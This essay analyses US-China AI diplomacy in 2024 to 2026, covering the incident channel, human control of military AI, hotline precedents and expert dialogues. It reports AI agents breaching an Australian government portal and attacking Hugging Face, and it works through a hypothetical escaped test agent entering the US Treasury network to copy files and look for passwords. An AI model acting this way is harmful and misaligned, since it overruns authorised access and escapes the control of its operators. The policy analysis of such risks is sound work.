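On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise was modest, because neither country was known to be planning to let a machine order a launch, and the statement did not cover AI that interprets warnings or drafts options for a leader.

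No second round followed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks on AI while incidents with advanced systems multiplied. Xiao is deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesman announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, cited American press reports that the summit agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither side confirmed this.

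While preparing for Xi's state visit to Washington in September, American officials proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, led this work. He suggested that later talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

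### What the two governments wrote

The visit produced a standing dialogue on AI and a promise to set up a channel for incidents. Each government published its own list of results. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American list, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) is the Chinese one. The two lists match almost word for word on AI.

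| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both countries would use the term "super intelligence" for applicable technologies, as Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026) reports. China's own list uses only "AI". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", without confirming or denying Trump's account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

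Differences in how two governments use AI terms are mostly harmless, but in an emergency a Chinese duty officer might not realize that an urgent message about a "super intelligence incident" refers to a faulty chatbot. The two governments could prevent this with a short glossary.

Each side also got a word it wanted. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit said the two countries would build their relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, both governments' texts said "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that respect includes respect for each side's "core interests and major concerns" (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). China routinely counts Taiwan among its core interests.

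The governments disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. A Chinese spokesman called them an important pathway for governing AI globally and wanted a central role for the United Nations, Yeni Şafak reports. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported dialogue but insisted that it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. A warning channel for accidents can work despite this dispute because it does not require the governments to agree on global rules, but joint testing standards would be harder.

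Neither list defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The lists also name no office to answer messages and set no deadline for replies. On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that the channel was operating.

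In the last item on China's list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This may prove just as useful, because if an AI system fired on a ship, naval officers would need to talk to each other within minutes, and a civilian channel for AI incidents might not reach them.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. He is the only source for this claim. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

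The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems. The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's, since human control of all AI would include weapons, but nobody could use it to show that Beijing had broken a military promise.

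Reuters quoted Bessent describing the promise in three ways, which would have different consequences. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". That would cover a ship's automatic defences, which may have only seconds to shoot down a missile. He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a major operation without a human being involved. Under the last version, a general could approve an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines.

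Even the strictest version might change little, because the American officers who approved strikes in the war with Iran were already "involved", however good or bad their judgement was. To protect judgement, a rule would have to specify what the approving officer must see and how many decisions one person may make in an hour. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also wants experts to work out concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or widen a war, because few such scenarios exist.

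Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what that meant, he answered that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

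The Shenzhen understanding may cover more than the Lima statement of 2024, but it is weaker because it rests on a finance minister's television interview, whereas both governments put the nuclear promise in Lima in writing. Oral understandings between leaders can have some effect if officials turn them into instructions. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told Global Times that this was now the task of the working teams on both sides.

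The Korea Times interpreted the September announcement as referring to the leaders' Shenzhen meeting, but it is also unclear whether their conversation counted as the exchange due in November. If it did, the specialists who would have to run the new dialogue have yet to meet as part of it.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi plans to attend (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). Tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 will leave less time for AI. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), expects the two sides to prefer easier subjects, such as farm trade, when they want visible results. Naming the offices that will run the incident channel should also be easy, and would be a better test of progress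 in Miami than another general promise.

### Will anyone answer?

Commentators have compared the AI channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to a direct link, which opened that August. It carried text rather than speech, to give leaders time to think and translators time to work carefully. Operators on both sides tested it around the clock.

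The link proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. The hotline delivered messages quickly but could not guarantee that they were true. When President Jimmy Carter used it in 1979 to protest about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

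The American record with China is worse. On 1 April 2001, a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, American officials, including the ambassador in Beijing, could not get senior Chinese officers to take their calls. The two countries later set up a telephone link between their defence ministries. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

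The United States and China already had a line for crisis calls in 2023, but Chinese officials often need approval from above before they speak to a foreign government, and in the first hours of a crisis their leaders may not have decided what to say. China also uses contact as leverage, and it suspended several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. At their summit in November 2023, both governments promised to restore the talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) considered this enough to meet rather minimal expectations.

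Some Chinese experts object on more principled grounds. They argue that American patrols near China's coast cause the danger, and that a crisis line encourages more patrols by making them safer. The argument has some logic, but it requires China to accept a higher risk of war to discourage the patrols. It also applies less well to AI accidents, because governments don't let AI agents escape on purpose to show resolve. China might therefore be more willing to answer calls about AI than calls about ships.

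A closer precedent is the cyber agreement that Barack Obama and Xi announced in September 2015. Both governments promised to respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and planned a hotline for cases where the responses fell short. They also promised not to steal business secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw less commercial hacking from China for a while, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise on business secrets. Cyber channels can help with ordinary cases while relations are good, but the 2015 agreement is no evidence that they would work in a confrontation.

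### An agent in a government network

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing how well an AI agent can break into computers, using rented servers in Malaysia. Because of a configuration error, the agent gets out and enters the US Treasury's network, copying files as it looks for passwords. The example is realistic, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June.

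The channel works best if China calls first, but the Chinese government can warn Washington only about an escape it knows about, and the Hangzhou company may not have noticed it. OpenAI took a week after the end of the July attack on Hugging Face to find that its own agents were probably responsible. If the Hangzhou company does notice, its managers may fear punishment and try to clean up quietly. An incident channel between governments therefore depends on each country requiring companies to report escapes within hours, without ruining those that do.

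In the more likely case, American defenders find the intruder before China reports it. They see hundreds of coordinated actions from Malaysian addresses and suspect a state operation. Officials in Washington must then decide whether the break-in counts as an "AI incident". If they wait until they are certain an AI agent did it, they will call too late. They also have to know whom to call. China's foreign ministry could receive the message but would know nothing about the test. Its Ministry of State Security could investigate, but American officials accuse that ministry of running many of China's hacking operations, so they would distrust its answer.

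The caller has to decide how much to reveal. To let China find the source, the Americans need to share the times of the intrusion, the addresses and some of the commands. Those details also show what American sensors can detect, which would help any Chinese spies already in the network. China would have a similar problem. The best evidence of an accident would be the company's records of the test, including the task it gave the agent, when the agent left its permitted area and which account rented the servers. But they would also reveal how good the agent is, and perhaps that the Chinese army was a customer.

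A simple denial is weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would also deny the attack. Suppose American officials think at first that there is a 40 percent chance that China attacked on purpose. They also think there is a 50 percent chance that an innocent Chinese government would explain itself within a day, and a 25 percent chance that a guilty one would offer a false explanation in that time. An explanation would then lower their estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack from 40 to 25 percent, and silence would raise it to 50 percent. If an innocent government would supply convincing records with its explanation 40 percent of the time, and a guilty one could forge them only 5 percent of the time, an explanation with such records would lower the estimate from 40 to about 8 percent.

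These figures are invented, but hard-to-forge evidence would matter most with many other figures too. Having a channel also creates a danger. Once both sides have promised to warn each other, silence looks suspicious, even if the company just hasn't noticed the problem or an official is waiting for permission to speak. Both governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that the first reply need only confirm receipt and promise an answer by a certain time.

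China could shut the agent down and let American defenders watch the intrusion stop. This would end the immediate harm and show that the Chinese side controlled the agent, but it would not show that the intrusion was an accident, since a state that had attacked on purpose could also stop. Records that the company could not have changed afterwards would be better evidence. For instance, the company could send a digital fingerprint of its test logs to an outside body every hour. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the logs' contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them later. The company could then show only the few relevant pages. This reduces the conflict between proof and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, although a company could still write false logs from the start.

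In a calm month, the worst likely result is a diplomatic quarrel. During a blockade of Taiwan, a president could learn of the same intrusion along with reports of Chinese ships leaving port, and officials might initially put the chance of an attack at 80 percent instead of 40. The explanation without records would then lower that estimate only to about 67 percent. Officials might cut the network's links or strike back before any reply arrived.

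Practice would help governments more than better technology would. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China also warns that others could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. She considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposes narrow steps, including scenario exercises, talks on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Governments that rehearsed such a malfunction would quickly learn whether their duty officers knew which company to call.

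### Agreements among many states

Other governments have tried to set wider rules for military AI, with less and less support from the two leading powers. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of 85 participating states signed the declaration, and both the United States and China declined.

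The declaration demanded little of governments. It had no legal force, and its 20 principles included human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, testing and training. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the difficulty a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible rules but do not want to limit themselves while rivals move ahead. That may explain why governments are reluctant to accept binding limits, but it explains less well why a government would refuse to promise testing and training, which its own army needs. The Trump administration's general dislike of international rules on AI is probably part of the reason.

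In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which commits states to test military AI, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final version left this out, and Biden and Xi made that commitment later, when they met.

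Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for over a decade. The forum works by consensus, so any state can block a treaty. The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but they are not binding. In November 2025, one of its committees voted 156 to 5 for a resolution that urged progress on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it. China had abstained on similar resolutions in the two previous years.

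These agreements help the states that join them. An ally that trains its officers to question a machine's advice will make fewer mistakes in a joint operation, and later negotiators can build on the common terms. But the agreements do little to reassure the United States and China about each other, since a promise by 35 other countries doesn't show what either of them will do.

The UN has also begun to address the disagreement over facts. In 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the opportunities and risks of AI. The United States was one of two countries that voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. The panel's mandate excludes military uses, so it could not settle a dispute over a rival's weapons. It could still give officials in both capitals the same account of what civilian systems can do, written by people who work for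 neither government.

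## Contacts between scientists, companies and cultures

American and Chinese experts discussed military AI for more than four years before their governments first held official talks on AI. Diplomats call talks between officials "track 1" and talks between experts without official authority "track 2". In "track 1.5" talks, officials join the experts but usually do not speak for their governments.

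### How unofficial talks can help, and how they fail

Experts from rival countries can try out wording that would seem like an offer if an official proposed it. They can do this because governments have "total deniability", as R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in such talks, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). For example, if American and Chinese officials each wrongly believed that the other country planned to let AI launch missiles without human approval, experts from both countries could compare published military doctrine, find no such plan on either side and draft a sentence ruling it out. They would then take the draft home to officials, who could adopt or ignore it.

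The experts may lack the evidence they need. Military officers and laboratory engineers know the most but are often not allowed to share it, while scholars who can talk freely may know little that isn't public. A Chinese professor cannot safely contradict Beijing in front of foreigners, and a former American official may defend a policy he helped to write. Deniability also has a drawback, because an agreement among experts binds nobody.

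Officials may also ignore the results. Edelman recalls that people in government have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies. They therefore need outside experts, but they may not read what the experts write. Weeks before the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* suggested topics for the meeting, including cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, and human oversight of weapons. Despite almost five years of expert talks, the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda, which is why Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, later called the meeting "shambolic".

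### Misunderstanding or conflicting interests?

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues argue that mistrust between East Asia and the West comes more from misunderstandings, and less from fundamental disagreements, than people often suppose. They drew on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan who already wanted to cooperate. Their argument rests mainly on examples, because nobody measured how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding.

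The best example is China's 2017 plan for AI. A common English translation says China aims to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues prefer "a primary AI innovation center of the world". Chinese has no articles, so the translator has to choose between "a" and "the". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, went much further than either version when he told an audience that by 2030 China "will dominate the industries of AI" and that the Chinese government had said so. A better translation corrects his claim about domination, but the plan was still ambitious. The same passage calls for Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level overall.

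China's social credit system was a collection of separate schemes, many aimed at fraud or corruption, but Western writers have also described it as a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that there are still reasons for concern about the system. Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been ten times too high, making an ordinary budget look like a crash programme.

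Chinese readers also misunderstand the West. Chinese scholars at the workshop said that people in China often judge Western attitudes to privacy by the United States alone and overlook Europe's different laws. But some American statements would give a Chinese officer reason to worry even when read correctly. Patrick Shanahan, then US deputy secretary of defence, wrote to his department's employees that many people talk about the threat from AI, but "we want to be the threat".

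Chinese AI researchers usually know English, but few of their American colleagues can read Chinese, so Americans depend more on translators. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend publishing several good translations of important documents, so that readers can see where the wording is uncertain. They also recommend rotating conferences between continents, running exchange programmes for young researchers, and jointly studying what people in different cultures hope for and fear from AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Yi Zeng, a co-author in Beijing, have followed some of this advice by running a series of workshops, which reached its third year in December 2022, according to CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023).

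People with different values can accept the same rule. An American lawyer might want a human to approve every strike so that a court can hold someone responsible, while a Chinese officer might want it so that the Communist Party keeps control of the army. Critics say such agreements can be too thin to mean much. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule is sturdier if people have several independent reasons to support it. That is plausible for a simple rule, but the lawyer and the officer might still disagree about who should approve a strike and what that person needs to know.

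Better translation can also expose a real disagreement. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which draws on consultations with people about AI ethics, reports that widely used ethical frameworks often fail in other countries because they assume one culture's idea of harm or fairness. Translating such a framework perfectly would make that difference easier to see but would not resolve it.

A more serious objection is that the United States and China have conflicting interests, which understanding will not remove. American export rules stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, even if the companies have a perfect translation of the rules. Both governments want to lead in AI, and both have plans for a war over Taiwan. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues admit that powerful states and companies may have little incentive to cooperate, and they leave a full analysis of power to later research.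 They answer that expert networks have influenced powerful governments before, for example on nuclear arms control and protecting the ozone layer.

In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The protest led Google not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, and Palantir's version of Maven later proposed targets in Iran.

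The objection is a good reason not to expect better understanding to make rivals friends. But talks can still be worthwhile, because rivals with opposed interests can both want to avoid an accidental war. Edelman says his own talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

### The talks on military AI

The longest-running of these talks bring together the Brookings Institution, an American think-tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The idea came up at a conference in Beijing in July 2019, and the first round took place that October. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, have paid for the talks, which usually take place in third countries. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

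Participants soon found they were using the same words for different things, so they began a glossary. They discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", in Munich in February 2024. They set each government's published definitions side by side instead of inventing compromise ones.

Such contacts can prevent serious misreadings. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human action. When China told the United Nations which autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable, it described a much narrower class, limited to weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. A ship's automatic gun with an off switch is autonomous by the American definition but falls outside the class China wants to ban. An American who overlooked the difference might think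 China had offered to give up far more than it had.

Xiao Qian, who has taken part in the talks since they began, says in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025) that they built understanding and trust among the experts, as their founders had hoped, but that tension between the two countries limited progress. Trust among a few dozen experts is useful in a crisis only if officials know which experts to ask and believe what they say.

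The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation in Geneva, consulted Chinese, American and other experts for two years and published a draft code of conduct for military AI in 2021. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted it. In May 2024, around the time of the official US-China talks in Geneva, experts with close ties to both governments also met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes their exchange as better planned and deeper than the official talks, but it relied on a preview from participants.

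Some dialogues include business. At an eighth round of U.S.-China talks on the digital economy, held in Beijing, former officials, scholars and people from industry discussed chips and AI and agreed on joint recommendations (the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025)). In August 2026 Chinese government agencies and American participants, including the Asia Society, met for a third track 1.5 dialogue with AI on the agenda (MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026)). Including business makes the talks more realistic, but it also brings in trade and export controls, where the two countries' interests conflict most.

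### Leading scientists and their companies

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) focus on the most extreme risks. Participants include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who work in Canada, and Andrew Yao, who works in China. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The group met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

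In Beijing, the scientists called for a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power or deceive its creators. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a further step of requiring developers to show their own governments that a system will not do such things. Countries could enforce this by denying market access to companies that refuse. Each government would inspect its own laboratories, so neither side would have to admit the other's inspectors, but each would have to trust the other's inspections. Engineers would still have to decide when ordinary help with programming becomes self-improvement.

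Famous scientists can get a hearing in both capitals, but they do not control the companies that build the most capable models. Contact between those companies is rarer and more secret. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice the previous year. At a summit in Seoul that May, the Chinese company Z.ai signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Google and other Western companies. They promised to publish how they would assess severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below certain limits. Each company sets its own limits, and no one enforces the promises.

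In April 2025 more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from American companies and Chinese universities, met in Singapore. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It assumes that rivals can share some safety research without giving up an advantage. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Unlike those devices, which do not help anyone win a war, better control over an AI model often makes the model more useful, so companies will want to keep some of the research to themselves.

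The World AI Conference, held every July in Shanghai, combines science, trade and diplomacy. The International Dialogues met in the city just before the 2025 conference. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi announced a year later. Foreign scientists who attend can meet Chinese developers who do not travel to the United States. But the visitors' presence also lends prestige to China's diplomatic plans, which gives American officials a reason to distrust what they report when they return.

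### Shared reports and shared tests

Governments can give their experts common evidence without negotiating. The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned a regular scientific review. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full control over the content.

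The report gives Chinese experts evidence they can cite at home without relying on the US government. In 2026, for example, Xiao used its findings on cyberattacks and biological weapons to argue for cooperation with Washington. The report cannot show which country is ahead, because it reviews general scientific evidence that doesn't include either country's secrets. Its political support has also weakened. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, while China and Britain supported it, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a newsletter that criticises the US decision.

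Joint testing has the opposite gap, since the United States takes part and China does not. In November 2024, government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed a network to compare their methods. In one exercise, they tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Swahili, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English and that people had to check the automatic scoring.

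China was not a founding member, and in early 2025 Chinese institutions set up their own AI safety association. When the British and American institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, their agreement was reassuring in London and Washington, but a Chinese official could dismiss the result as the work of two allies. Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing safety forums. Chinese and American testers could start modestly by running the same test on an old open-weight model and comparing their scores. This would reveal differences in method without exposing either country's best systems.

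Most countries have little say in any of this. Kenya was the only African founder of the testing network, and the talks between Americans and Chinese exclude everyone else by design. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) notes that all UN members were invited to Geneva in July 2026 for their first meeting devoted to AI governance. More than 1,500 written submissions were made beforehand. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments apparently worry more about missing out on AI than about a race between the superpowers, but they can still be drawn into that race. For instance, if American investigators traced an escaped AI agent to servers in Malaysia, they would need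 Malaysian help.

### Visas, export law and suspicion

Many experts never get to meet their foreign counterparts. Participants in the 2019 workshop knew of meetings about Chinese AI from which the organisers had excluded Chinese researchers. In 2020 the United States barred graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that it believed were helping China's military acquire civilian technology. Holding conferences outside the United States avoids its visa system, but Chinese scientists may also need permission to leave China. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets.

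American export law can apply to conversations within the United States. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same room, the law may treat it as an export to China. Published research is exempt, so scientists can discuss a paper but perhaps not the unpublished details they would need to settle a disagreement about it. Lawyers for a company or university may tell staff to avoid the subject, which is safer for the employer but further limits what scientists can discuss.

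Suspicion of espionage discourages contact even among people who have done nothing wrong. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. In 2021 it charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding ties to China, and dropped the case a year later. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023, giving foreign researchers more reason to be careful there.

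Suspicion of these contacts has some basis, because intelligence services recruit scientists and collect what they say. As with arms inspections, the details most likely to convince the other side are often the most useful to its spies. Organisers can reduce the problem by agreeing on subjects in advance, using published material and meeting in a third country, but these precautions also make participants less likely to learn anything new.

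### Did expert talks ever change policy?

Supporters of AI dialogues often cite the Pugwash conferences, where American, Soviet and other scientists met from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that the scientists kept sharing views even when cooperation between their governments seemed very distant. This shows that scientists can stay in contact while their governments are hostile, but it doesn't show that the contact changed policy.

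The negotiations on a nuclear test ban provide better evidence. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed placing sealed, automatic instruments in both countries to tell underground tests from earthquakes. Khrushchev took up the idea within months, offering Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory in a letter that December. But the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

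Scientists may have had more influence on the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. From 1964, American participants at the Pugwash conferences argued that such defences would make the other side build more missiles. Premier Kosygin still argued for missile defence to President Johnson in 1967, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied Soviet sources, concluded that these contacts had helped persuade Soviet scientists who advised their leaders.

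Other explanations are credible. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and the United States had begun building a system that the Soviet Union wanted to stop. The scientists probably spread an argument that governments accepted once it suited their interests. Few AI researchers have the access to leaders that these scientists had, and even they needed eight years.

The best candidate for a similar success in AI is Biden and Xi's statement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Months earlier, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reported agreeing that humans must control the "final decision to use nuclear weapons". Colin Kahl, who led the American team, linked the talks to the leaders' statement two months later.

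The timing and wording fit his account, but the idea was not new. A 2022 US policy review, completed while Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief, had already committed the government to keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions. The principle may therefore have passed from American policy into the expert talks as well as from the talks into policy. The talks' most likely contribution was to show American officials that China might accept it. Proving more would require records from both governments showing who proposed the sentence and why.

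Later official texts are even harder to trace to expert advice. The incident channel that the two governments promised in September 2026 resembles what Xiao and other experts had recommended. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July, so officials had an obvious reason to think of one themselves. Neither government's list of what the summit agreed includes the ban on self-improving AI that the scientists proposed in Beijing.
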